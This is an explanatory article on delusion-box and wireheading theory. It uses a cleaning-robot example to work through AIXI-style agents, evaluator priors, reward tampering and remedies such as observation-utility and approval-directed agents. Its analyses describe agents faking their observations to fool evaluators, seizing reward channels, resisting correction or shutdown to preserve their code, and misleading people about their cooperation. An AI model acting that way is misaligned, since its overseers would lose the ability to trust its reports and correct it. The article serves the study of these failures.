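# Delusion-box scenarios and the evaluator's judgement that faked observations are unlikely

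## Agents, observations and evaluators

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent replace its observations of the world with ones it chooses. Ring and Orseau introduced the idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) as a hypothetical device for asking what very capable artificial agents would do if they could control their own inputs. For example, suppose a robot's job is to clean a room, and a person elsewhere in the building rates its work every evening by looking through the robot's camera. The robot can earn a good rating either by cleaning the room or by taping a photograph of the room when clean over the lens.

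Researchers model such cases as a loop in which the agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation (here a camera image), and the agent receives a numerical reward (here the rating). Rewards can be rare. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a chess player that gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The history is the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. In Hutter's model, the environment supplies both observations and rewards. Other models add an evaluator, a person or process that looks at all or part of the history and assigns the rewards. The online post *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* describes such a model, in which the agent, environment and evaluator all see the same history and each contributes one part of it.

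The agent's history contains only pictures of the room. The true state is how the world actually is, whether or not anyone observes it. The usual formalism for an agent that cannot see the true state directly is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) uses it to show how an agent can fake its observations. An action a moves the world from state s to a new state s′, and the agent then receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a). The agent's reward depends only on o, while the reward the designer intended depends on the true state. As long as an action affects the image only by changing the room, the image is evidence about the room. The paper calls such actions task-focused. But the notation also allows a to affect o directly, and an agent with such an action can raise its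 reward without changing the room.

This line is harder to draw in a real room than on paper. A photograph taped to a lens is part of the world, and if a modeller includes it in s′, the image depends on the state alone and taping counts as task-focused. The same difficulty arises in an example that Africa and Ting take from a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which a robotic gripper learned to place itself between a fully working camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. It helps to call an observation manufactured when its content was determined by the agent rather than by the part of the world it seems to show. By that test, both the gripper's image and the photograph are manufactured, however one writes down the state.

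### From the image back to the room

The evaluator has to work backwards from the image to the room, and the standard way to do so is Bayes' rule. A prior is the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before taking the evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. For a hypothesis H and evidence E the rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

One multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

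Suppose that before seeing the image, the evaluator assigns a probability of 70% to a clean room, 29% to a dirty room with nothing over the lens, and 1% to a dirty room with a photograph of a clean room over the lens. The image then shows a clean room. This image is certain in the first and third cases and impossible in the second. Multiplying each prior probability by the probability of the image in that case gives 0.70, 0 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.71, gives posterior probabilities of about 98.6% for the clean room and 1.4% for the dirty room with the photograph.

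The image rules out an unobstructed dirty room, but the clean room is still 70 times as probable as the photograph, as it was before the evaluator looked. Both hypotheses predict the image equally well, so only the prior distinguishes them. To do better, the evaluator needs an observation that is more probable under one than the other. Suppose the wall clock in the image does not move. A clock in a photograph is always motionless, whereas one in a clean room would need a dead battery, which might have a chance of 1 in 100. Applying the rule again raises the probability of the photograph from 1.4% to about 59%.

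### AIXI

Much of the theory concerns AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which reasons in this way about all computable environments at once, meaning every computer program that takes in the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. Simpler environments start with more weight. A program ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI discards each program whose output conflicts with the history. It uses the remaining programs to calculate the expected reward of each available action (the average of the possible totals, each weighted by its probability), assuming that it will go on choosing well later, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run AIXI. It is only limit-computable, which means that a computer could approach its choices by ever longer calculation without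 in general knowing when it had reached them, and Hutter describes it as more a theory or definition than an algorithm. It remains a standard reference point, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object that AIXI is also idealised as standing outside its environment and interacting with it only through fixed channels, unlike a robot whose arm can reach its own camera.

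A delusion box is a mechanism in the environment that, for certain actions, returns whatever observation the agent chooses. AIXI's hypotheses include programs that describe environments containing such a box. Because AIXI maximises a sum of rewards, a reward from the box counts as much as one earned by doing the task.

### Wireheading

Researchers call the result wireheading: getting high reward by taking over the reward or its inputs instead of doing the task. The name refers to a physical wire, like those used in experiments on rats. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) reported that rats would work for an electric current delivered to certain parts of the brain. According to the memoir of James Olds in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the discovery began when an experimenter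 pressed a hand-held button to give quarter-second bursts of current to a rat in an open field. Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. The laboratory later tested the effect in an operant chamber, a box with a lever that the animal can press. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, records that some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour.

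Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares an agent using a delusion box to a wireheaded rat. He finds the analogy precise for an agent that learns from rewards, since the rat increases its reward by pushing a bar and the agent increases its observed reward by using the box. An agent with no reward signal has nothing that corresponds to the current in the rat's wire, but its objective may still depend on what it observes, and a delusion box can supply observations that satisfy that objective. Hibbard therefore considers the box a natural way to extend the idea of wireheading to such agents.

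Usage of the word "wireheading" varies. Africa and Ting treat it as a special case of reward hacking, the broader practice of exploiting a badly specified reward. In ordinary reward hacking, they say, the measurement works as designed but captures the designer's intention poorly, and the remedy is a better measure. In wireheading, the agent interferes with the measurement itself, so a better measure helps only if the agent cannot interfere with that too. They classify the gripper as reward hacking, which seems doubtful on their own definition. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) applies the word to agents that could raise an internal signal of satisfied need. These agents ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it was the optimal policy at every setting the experimenters checked.

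Whether an ideal agent would wirehead was at first an open question. In a list of puzzles about how AIXI might behave in human society, Hutter guessed that it would probably not take "drugs", meaning hack its reward system, because an agent that died as a result would collect little reward in the long run. He then referred readers to Ring and Orseau, whose first set of agents cannot die, so this reason does not apply to them. Hutter's list also describes the agent manipulating or threatening its teacher, which is another way to get more reward.

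### What an objective can be about

The cleaning robot's designer could make it maximise the sum of its ratings, maximise the number of evenings on which its camera shows a clear floor, or pursue a floor that is in fact clear. These objectives are about rewards received, observations and the true state, respectively. People call all of them "utility functions", since the term means only a rule that gives a value to something, so one has to ask in each case whether that something is a state, an observation or a history. Ring and Orseau give values to histories and treat the reward as one component of the observation. On their scheme, an agent that maximises its ratings is therefore a special case of an agent with an observation-based objective, one whose value depends only on what is observed.

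The photograph fully satisfies the camera objective. It also satisfies the ratings objective if the evaluator mistakes the image for a view of the room. It does not help satisfy an objective about the floor itself. However, the robot knows the floor only through its observations, so to pursue that objective it needs a model of the world from which to infer the floor's state. Hibbard favours objectives of this kind and accepts that they require an accurate model.

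For the two objectives that the photograph can satisfy, Africa and Ting prove that manipulation is the better choice under weak assumptions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, one action always produces an observation worth 1 whatever the state of the world, and no task-focused action has an expected reward above some limit r, which is less than 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, so the most an agent can collect from now on is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which it gets by manipulating at every step. An agent that works on the task for one step gets at most r in expectation at that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards, so its expected total is lower by at least 1 − r. This holds for every γ, so manipulation is better however much the agent values later rewards. If honest cleaning has an expected reward of 0.8, a day of it lowers the robot's expected total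 from that day on by at least 0.2.

The proof assumes that the manipulating action is available in every state and never fails. A robot in a building may not know whether it has such an action.

### Two deceptions and two probabilities

A delusion box can distort the agent's own inputs, the evaluator's view, or both. Ring and Orseau place theirs between the environment and the agent, and have no separate evaluator. If the evaluator looks through the robot's own camera, a photograph over the lens blocks both views, and the robot can no longer see the chairs it might bump into. If the evaluator relies on a ceiling camera, the robot can tape the photograph over that one, misleading only the evaluator while keeping its own clear view of the dirt.

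P(DB) is the agent's probability that a working delusion box is available to it. It is easily confused with q, the evaluator's prior probability that the observations can be, or are being, manufactured. In the example above, q was the 1% for the photograph. The "can be" matters when the evaluator also sees the agent's actions, as in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, where the evaluator starts with a prior over the possible states of the world and updates it by Bayes' rule. An evaluator might watch the robot raise its arm to the lens and not suspect a fake, because it is almost sure that there is no photograph in the building.

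P(DB) and q can differ widely, because the robot may have tried the tape and the evaluator may never have thought of it. They also have different roles in the calculation. Suppose the robot maximises its expected rating, and the evaluator's rating equals the posterior probability that the room is clean, which was 0.986 after a clean image. The robot assigns a 95% probability to the tape holding. If the tape falls off, the camera shows the dirty room and the rating is 0. Cleaning succeeds 80% of the time, and the rating is also 0 if it fails. The expected rating is then 0.95 × 0.986 ≈ 0.94 for taping and 0.80 × 0.986 ≈ 0.79 for cleaning.

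A much more suspicious evaluator might have priors of 40% for the clean room, 30% for the unobstructed dirty room and 30% for the photograph. It would rate a clean image 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57. The expected rating drops to 0.54 for taping and 0.46 for cleaning, so taping still has the higher expected rating, by the same ratio as before. Because the evaluator sees the same image either way, it has to lower its rating as much for a robot that cleaned as for one that taped up the photograph. The robot's choice would change if P(DB) were below 80%, or if something like the wall clock made the two images differ.

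That result holds for a robot that maximises its ratings, but other agents may respond to q differently. Evaluators tend to start with a low q because most cameras show what is in front of them. The question is whether an agent can satisfy an observation-based objective by faking the observations, and whether it helps that the evaluator thinks this is unlikely.

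## Ring and Orseau's delusion box and four kinds of agent

A photograph taped over a lens shows one fixed scene. The device that Ring and Orseau describe is programmable, so it can show the agent anything. They split everything outside the agent into an inner environment, where the task is, and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. At each step the inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives the result:

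o = d(oᵉ)

Each of the agent's actions is a pair ⟨d, aᵉ⟩, in which aᵉ goes to the inner environment and d is a program that the box runs on the agent's observations. Initially, d is the identity function, so an agent that leaves the box alone receives every observation unchanged. The cleaning robot could, in a single action, drive to its charger (aᵉ) and turn the camera image into a picture of a clean floor (d). The inner environment has no access to the program, so nothing in the room can react to it.

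The agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts. P(DB) is the total probability it assigns to environments with a delusion box. In 2011 the box was only theoretical, and the results about it are arguments about what ideal agents would choose. Experimenters have since built small grid-world versions.

### How the agents choose

The four agents in the paper are all variants of AIXI. Each has a prior ρ over computable environments, a utility function u that gives a value to every history, and a horizon function w that determines how much each future step counts. For a history h, ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environments whose output agrees with h. The value of taking action a after history h is

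v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) × v(hao).

In words, the agent considers every observation o that might follow, multiplies the value of the history that would result by the probability of o, and adds up the products. The value of a history is

v(h) = w(t, k) × u(h) + maxₐ v(ha),

where t is the step at which the agent is deciding and k is the length of h. This adds the utility of having reached h, weighted by the horizon function, to the value of the best action available from there. Each equation refers to the other, so the calculation runs forward through all possible futures. The agent then takes the action with the highest value. Because the probabilities depend on the history, the calculation also takes account of what the agent would learn from an action and how it could use that later.

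The equations contain only observations that have passed through the box, and they do not include the true state. Whether an agent has any use for unaltered observations therefore depends on u and w, the only terms that differ between the four agents.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | All steps up to m ahead, equally |
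| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each counting half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicted its input, otherwise 0 | All steps up to m ahead, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | Only the step m ahead |

### The reinforcement-learning agent

The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to replace the reward in each observation with 1, the maximum, and leave the rest unchanged. Ring and Orseau determine when it will do this by comparing the value of trying the box with the value of leaving it alone, on a scale where the maximum reward is worth 1. Let r be the reward the agent expects if the box exists and the agent does not use it.

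Trying the box is worth at least P(DB) × 1, since a working box yields a reward of 1 and no reward can be below 0. Leaving it alone is worth at most

P(DB) × r + (1 − P(DB)) × 1 = 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r),

since the agent expects r if there is a box and cannot get more than 1 if there is none. The agent will certainly use the box once the least it can expect from trying exceeds the most it can expect from not trying:

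P(DB) > 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r).

Collecting the terms in P(DB) gives P(DB) × (2 − r) > 1, or

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r).

The threshold is about 0.56 for r = 0.2, 0.67 for r = 0.5, and 0.91 for r = 0.9. An agent that does well without the box has less to gain from it, so it needs to be more confident in it.

Both estimates are crude. One assumes that a failed attempt earns nothing. The other assumes that honest work earns the maximum whenever there is no box, which is odd because the same work earns 0.2 when there is one. Ring and Orseau therefore claim only that the condition is sufficient, meaning that the agent uses the box by this point at the latest and may switch much earlier.

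Suppose instead that honest work earns r whether or not there is a box. Trying the box is worth P(DB), so the agent tries it when P(DB) exceeds r. This lowers the threshold from 0.56 to 0.2 for r = 0.2, but hardly changes it for r = 0.9. The cleaning robot with an 80% chance of cleaning successfully was an example. It preferred the tape once P(DB) passed 80%, whereas the formula 1/(2 − r) gives a threshold of 83%.

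A failed attempt may also lose the robot less than a day's reward. An action in this construction has two parts, so a robot could keep cleaning with aᵉ while sending a program d to a box that might not exist, whereas a robot with a roll of tape has to stop cleaning to use it. If sending the program does not interfere with the cleaning, the first robot loses nothing by trying, and any P(DB) above zero is enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

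The idea that a reward-maximising agent would try to control its reward signal predates the delusion box. An entry on the online forum LessWrong (2013) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with a similar argument, made in an SL4 mailing list message archived under January 2005. He argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. Ring and Orseau's delusion box made it possible to calculate a threshold and also covers agents that receive no reward.

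### The goal-seeking agent

The goal-seeking agent's goal is a condition on its observations, and it can reach that goal only once. Suppose the robot's goal is to receive five images in a row, each showing a different room of a flat with a clean floor. The shortest string of observations that satisfies this goal has length s = 5. Suppose cleaning the rooms and then filming them takes l = 12 steps.

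Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. Faking the five images is therefore worth at least P(DB) × 2^−s, while the real route is worth at most 2^−l. The agent uses the box no later than when

P(DB) > 2^(s − l).

The threshold here is 2^−7, or about 0.8%, so a robot that was 99% sure it had no box would still try to use one. If the real route were only one step longer than the fake one, the threshold would be 50%. If the routes were the same length, it would be 100%, which P(DB) can never exceed.

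The very low threshold comes mostly from the agent's impatience. If each step of delay reduced the value by 1% instead of half, the threshold would be about 40%. This figure includes the agent's option of cleaning the rooms after a failed attempt, since an agent that spends five steps discovering that it has no box can still reach the goal in another twelve. Without that option, the threshold would be 0.99^7, or about 93%. For the original agent the option makes almost no difference, because halving the value seventeen times leaves almost nothing.

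### The prediction-seeking agent

The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input. It uses Solomonoff induction, predicting the observation that is most probable given its prior and history. Ring and Orseau explain that each error eliminates at least half the total weight of the environments still consistent with the history. The agent therefore makes about −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it identifies an environment q with prior weight ρ(q). If the true environment has a prior weight of 2^−1000, that is about 1,000 errors.

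Together, the environments with a box have more weight than any one of them. If their total weight is 2^−10, the agent needs only about ten errors to conclude that it has some kind of box, long before it knows what the world behind the box is like. Once environments with a box make up more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output something predictable, such as a black image at every step, and makes no more errors.

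This argument has a gap because, while d is the identity function, a world with a box produces the same observations as the same world without one. Errors made during that time are therefore not evidence for a box, and the agent has to try other programs to find out whether there is one.

The prediction-seeking and goal-seeking agents lose their view of the world when they use the box, because they have to replace the observation itself. The reinforcement-learning agent replaces only its reward. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information from the world.

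### Would the agent find the box?

All these results depend on P(DB) becoming high enough. The paper assumes in a footnote that the agent has already explored its environment and that its estimate of P(DB) is as high as the argument requires.

A long horizon makes this assumption more plausible. Suppose the cleaning robot expects a reward of 0.8 a day from cleaning and plans for N days, including today. One attempt with the tape will settle whether it works. If it does, the robot gets 1 today and every day after. If it does not, the robot gets 0 today and goes back to cleaning tomorrow. The expected total from trying is

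P(DB) × N + (1 − P(DB)) × 0.8 × (N − 1),

compared with 0.8 × N from cleaning every day. Trying is better when P(DB) > 4/(N + 4). That is 80% for a robot that plans for a single day, 12% for one that plans for 30 days, and 1.1% for one that plans for a year. A robot with a long horizon will experiment with boxes that it thinks probably do not exist. It might also learn about them by accident, for example if someone hangs a coat in front of the camera and the rating changes.

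However, an agent may consider an experiment too dangerous. Suppose the robot plans for a year and gives the tape a 5% chance of working, well above the threshold of 1.1%. If it also thinks there is a 1% chance that touching the lens will shut it down for good, cleaning every day becomes very slightly better, so it never touches the lens and never learns whether the danger was real. Ring and Orseau make the same kind of argument about an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. They describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never takes that action again, even if the action has since become harmless.

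Ring and Orseau took the technique from earlier work on AIXI, and Orseau notes in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that AIXI can settle into suboptimal behaviour in certain situations. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* therefore claims more than they showed when it cites them for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". They showed only that AIXI uses a delusion box if it comes to consider one probable enough. Whether it does depends on its prior and its early experience.

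### Testing whether reward follows the world or the signal

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a reason why a capable agent would look for such a mechanism. The agent in the paper has to learn its goal from its observations. Suppose people send a robot a large reward whenever the floor is clean, and leave it to work out what they want. It may conclude that they want a clean floor, or that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them. In the paper's terms, the agent cannot separate the message from its referent, the thing the message is about.

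As long as the robot only cleans, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so the rewards cannot show which is right. To test them, the robot has to make the floor and the signal disagree. It could leave the floor dirty and try to make the channel deliver a high reward anyway. If it receives a 1, the hypothesis that reward follows the floor predicted wrongly. If someone notices and sends a 0, the result is still consistent with the hypothesis that reward follows the signal, because the signal carried a 0. The robot has learned only that this way of interfering does not work. No observation can refute the signal hypothesis, and an agent that believes this hypothesis has an incentive to take control of its reward.

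The paper reaches this conclusion "given a few assumptions", and the example depends on several. The agent must be able to think of the signal hypothesis and to interfere with the channel, and it must lose little by running the experiment compared with what it could gain. The result also depends on how strongly the agent's prior favours the floor. If the robot gives the signal hypothesis a probability of 2% and is confident that it can fake the signal, the calculation with the tape applies, and the robot will run the experiment if it plans for a year. If it gives the hypothesis a probability of one in a million, it will run the experiment only if it plans for about 4 million days, or 11,000 years. In practice such a prior would prevent the experiment, but it is hard to give the robot one because the rewards provide no grounds for it.

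The paper discusses, with reservations, a remedy called myopia, which means making the agent care only about the near future. In the robot's case, shortening the horizon from a year to a day raises the threshold from 1.1% back to 80%. However, the robot will then not plan ahead for legitimate purposes either. The argument is about agents that plan to maximise reward. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses whether systems trained with rewards become such agents at all.

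### Agents that can die

The agents so far risk nothing by using the box, because nothing can destroy them. In a companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, Orseau and Ring let agents rewrite their own code while the environment could only read it. An agent could then make itself unable to pursue its utility function, and they call such an agent mortal. In the delusion-box paper, they also let the environment write the code. The agent's action now includes a proposed next version of its program, and the environment returns the version that will run.

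Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. They consider a simple case in which the environment either leaves the reinforcement-learning agent intact or replaces it with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. An intact agent that knows its environment sets the box to give it a reward of 1 at every step. It therefore receives 1 exactly when its code is intact, so it has the same utility function as the survival agent and acts identically. The reinforcement-learning agent still receives accurate information about the world alongside its faked reward, so it can watch for threats to its code.

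This undermines Hutter's guess that AIXI would stay off "drugs" because they might kill it. If the drug is harmless to the code, the agent can take it and put all its remaining effort into staying alive. The comparison with Olds's rats is also misleading, because a rat pressing a lever for a day does little to protect itself, while this agent has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. The University of Oxford article *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports a more drastic conclusion from the work of Cohen and his colleagues, that under two assumptions a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food. That conclusion requires an agent able to win such a competition. The argument about survival shows only that the agent would want to preserve its code, and how much harm this caused would depend on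 the threats it faced and the means it had.

The results for the other two agents that use the box are less clear. To use it, they have to overwrite the observations that might warn them of danger. The goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Or it might pursue its goal without the box, if that was not too dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent needs information to stay alive, but new information causes prediction errors. Ring and Orseau think it would probably still find the box appealing.

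### The knowledge-seeking agent

Of the four agents, only the knowledge-seeking agent does not benefit from manufactured observations. Its utility is −ρ(h), so it does best when its history rules out as many environments as possible. If the agent programs the box to show a purple floor, every environment with a box predicts a purple floor, so the image rules out none of them. Suppose the environments with a box have a total weight of 1 in 100 and the true environment has a weight of 1 in a million. However long the agent watches its own images, ρ(h) cannot fall below 1 in 100. By looking at the real room, it can eliminate environments with other rooms and bring ρ(h) down towards 1 in a million.

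Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, asked Orseau for the intuition behind this. Orseau replied that an agent cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would introduce. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent cannot satisfy by faking. He distinguished it from trying to predict every possible future, which an agent could achieve by entering a trap where its observations were the same whatever it did. The knowledge-seeking agent does not value such a trap, because observations it can fully predict rule nothing out.

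The other agents have to give up some expected utility to explore, whereas exploration is the knowledge-seeking agent's only goal. It is therefore the most likely of the four to discover a delusion box and the least likely to keep using it.

On this basis Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be best suited to implementing an artificial general intelligence. The support for this is weaker than it sounds. They present their results as "statements" and "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. They claim only that a version of this agent that already knows which environment it is in will not use the box consistently, and they expect the version that has to learn this to behave similarly. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proves that, for a class of horizon functions, the agent's behaviour becomes optimal in the long run, but as he told Muehlhauser,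 the agent works only in deterministic environments, where the same actions always lead to the same observations.

This matters when observations contain random noise. A deterministic program predicts one definite sequence of observations for a given sequence of actions, so when a pixel on a television screen turns black or white at random, about half of the remaining programs, by weight, will have predicted the wrong colour. A screen with 1,000 such pixels reduces ρ(h) by a factor of about 2^1000 with each new frame. Looking around the room reduces it far less once the agent knows what is there. Orseau said that the agent might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", and that one could well regard this as self-delusion. The agent can do this without a delusion box, and the static is not a faked observation, because the agent has no control over its content and the camera shows it accurately.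 An agent can therefore be immune to faked observations and still learn nothing useful about the world.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) repaired this defect with an agent called KL-KSA, whose hypotheses can include chance. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The agent values an observation by how much it changes the probabilities of its hypotheses. Suppose it is undecided between two hypotheses, that a coin is fair and that it always lands heads. A single tails rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent learns nothing from further tosses, although it still cannot predict them. The original agent would have counted every toss as knowledge. Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead into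 inescapable traps, and learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. They also report toy experiments in which it behaved as they expected.

Orseau's claim that an agent cannot fake knowledge also depends on the agent remembering what it has done. In another paper, he and Ring considered environments that can read and rewrite the agent's memory of its history. He told Muehlhauser that the agent would generally have difficulty noticing such changes. If the robot forgot that it had taped up the photograph, it could mistake the photograph for new information about the room.

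Even with a reliable memory and no noise, the knowledge-seeking agent is safe only in the sense that it does not deceive itself. Its utility function gives no weight to what people want from it. Orseau presents it as a completely autonomous agent that needs no teacher and aims to explore its world. A cleaning robot built this way would leave its lens uncovered and look behind all the furniture, but it would clean the floor only if it could learn something by doing so. It would also have a reason to resist modification, because it must keep its code to continue choosing informative actions. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that his model-based objectives also avoid self-delusion, and an objective of that kind could include keeping the floor clean.

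## Judging plans by the present utility function or by a model of the world

A knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from faked images, but it doesn't value a clean floor either. Researchers have proposed two changes that would let a designer choose the agent's goal. One is to have the agent compare plans using its present utility function, and the other is to have the utility function take the agent's model of the world as its input. Each change blocks a different kind of cheating, so an agent with only one of them can still cheat in the way the other would prevent.

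Suppose the cleaning robot is planning for the next 30 evenings. A file in its memory contains its utility function, a program that takes each evening's camera image and outputs 1 if the floor looks clean and 0 if it looks dirty. The robot is considering three plans. It can clean every day, which works 80% of the time. It can rewrite the file so that the program outputs 1,000 for any image, and then stay on its charger. Or it can leave the file alone and tape a photograph of the clean room over its lens. The photograph has a 95% chance of holding for all 30 evenings and otherwise falls off at once. If the robot does not clean, the floor will be dirty every evening.

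### Why the robot leaves its utility function alone

A robot that maximises the sum of the file's future outputs will rewrite the file, because it expects 30,000 from doing so, compared with 28.5 from the photograph and 24 from cleaning. Guarding the file does not remove this incentive. Demski and Garrabrant imagine building the reward button into the agent as a black box. The box works out what rewards people would want to give and punishes any attempt to modify it. An agent that maximises the box's output and understands its situation will still try to take control of the box. They argue that the incentive disappears if the agent uses the box as it is now to evaluate the expected outcomes of its plans.

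The robot would first predict that if it rewrote the file and stayed on its charger, its camera would show 30 images of a dirty floor. It would then give those images to the present file, which outputs 0 for each. The robot can also predict that the rewritten file would output 1,000 every evening, but the present function gives no value to the future contents of a file. Rewriting therefore scores 0 and cleaning scores 24, so the designer does not have to forbid or punish tampering.

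Daniel Dewey described this kind of agent in 2011 and called it an observation-utility maximiser. His agent can also be unsure what its utility function is. The online post *Value learners & wireheading* explains how it chooses. The agent considers every possible future history h and every candidate utility function U, and calculates

value of action a = Σₕ P(h | a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h).

The second sum averages the utility of h over the candidate functions, weighting each function by its probability given h. The designer has to specify in advance what counts as evidence for one function over another.

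### What happens when people correct the function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the same idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. They describe it as a small change to the sum the agent maximises. Let R(S; Θ) be the reward that a function Θ gives to a state S. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ is the function in place at step t. The modified agent, deciding at step k, instead maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

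This leaves open how the agent will treat later changes to its function. A robot that cares about its present goal might prevent its owner from correcting a mistake in the file, because with a different file it would stop pursuing that goal. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the agent starts with a function that rewards rocks. A user on one tile corrects the function if the agent walks over it. Two other tiles let the agent switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

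An agent that maximises future reward sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that judges plans by its present function, and takes into account how a new function would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and the switches and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that judges plans by its present function but plans as if it would always follow that function. This agent has no reason to protect or change the function, so it does not avoid the user, and it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

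The last design seems clearly better, but it doesn't protect against accidental changes to the function. The analysis also assumes that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the file containing the function, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that it would cooperate.

### Why it may still use the photograph

Judging plans by the present utility function does not stop the cleaning robot from using the photograph. The present function outputs 1 for every image of a clean floor, so the photograph still scores 28.5 and cleaning scores 24. The robot tapes up the photograph without altering the function, which works exactly as its designer wrote it.

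Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, makes the same point about a system that learns from examples to recognise successful bridge-building. If its goal is whatever this classifier recognises, it has an incentive to play a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera, even if it judges plans by its present classifier. The designer can add examples with a television in front of the camera, labelled as failures. But nobody can anticipate every such trick, and the rest of the system may keep learning while the classifier stays the same.

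Observation-utility agents solve what Demski calls the "easy problem of wireheading", the temptation to hack whatever supplies the reward. He treats the bridge as a separate problem, that of giving an agent goals about its environment. With both problems, a designer can waste a lot of effort patching individual tricks when the whole approach needs to change.

### Having a person judge the plan

A person could judge the robot's plan instead of the resulting image. If the owner saw only the image, she might give the photograph a good rating, but she would reject a plan to tape it over the lens.

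Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents are supposed to work this way, taking actions that a person would approve of now rather than planning to win as much approval as possible later. The idea also addresses what Demski calls the hard problem of wireheading, which arises when an observation-utility agent takes its goal from people. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a drug that makes people want nothing except the drug. An agent trying to satisfy human preferences might hand it out, since the resulting preferences are easy to satisfy, but a person who has not taken the drug would reject the plan.

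Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, sets out the parallel. An observation-utility agent evaluates a plan to edit its utility function with the unedited function, and an approval-directed agent evaluates a plan to brainwash its supervisor with the judgement of the supervisor as she is now. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's proposed way to train such agents, which Byrnes thinks would not work very well.)

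Demski raised two difficulties that remain unresolved, and Byrnes expands on both. A person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and a useful AI system might need to evaluate billions or trillions. No human supervisor could evaluate that many, so the agent would need a learned substitute, whose judgement may differ from the supervisor's. The approach may also limit what the agent can do. An agent inventing a new technology may make plans involving concepts that the supervisor has never heard of, and neither she nor an imitation of her can judge those plans.

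Byrnes's evidence that the approach could work at all comes from human psychology. He describes a man, Alex, who admires an honest person named Hugh. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but he doesn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest, because the Hugh he imagines while making the plan is appalled by it. People do sometimes behave this way, but Byrnes accepts that other motives can outweigh this one, and he says he does not know whether the comparison leads to a safe design. A commenter on the post also worried that if imagined approval drifts away from what is actually good, nothing corrects it.

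Everitt and colleagues discuss another way to deal with the drug, which builds on work by Stuart Armstrong and others. The agent estimates what reward function people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and pursues that function. Drugging people does not change which function they would have given it under that policy. However, the agent may ignore a genuine correction if people would not have made it under the harmless policy. The agent also has an incentive to learn what the function is, so it might interrogate people.

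### Letting the function take actions into account

A designer could also give the utility function more than an image as input. Dewey's utility functions take whole histories, including the agent's actions, so the function could output 0 for every image that follows the action of taping something over the lens. The photograph would then score 0, and the robot would clean.

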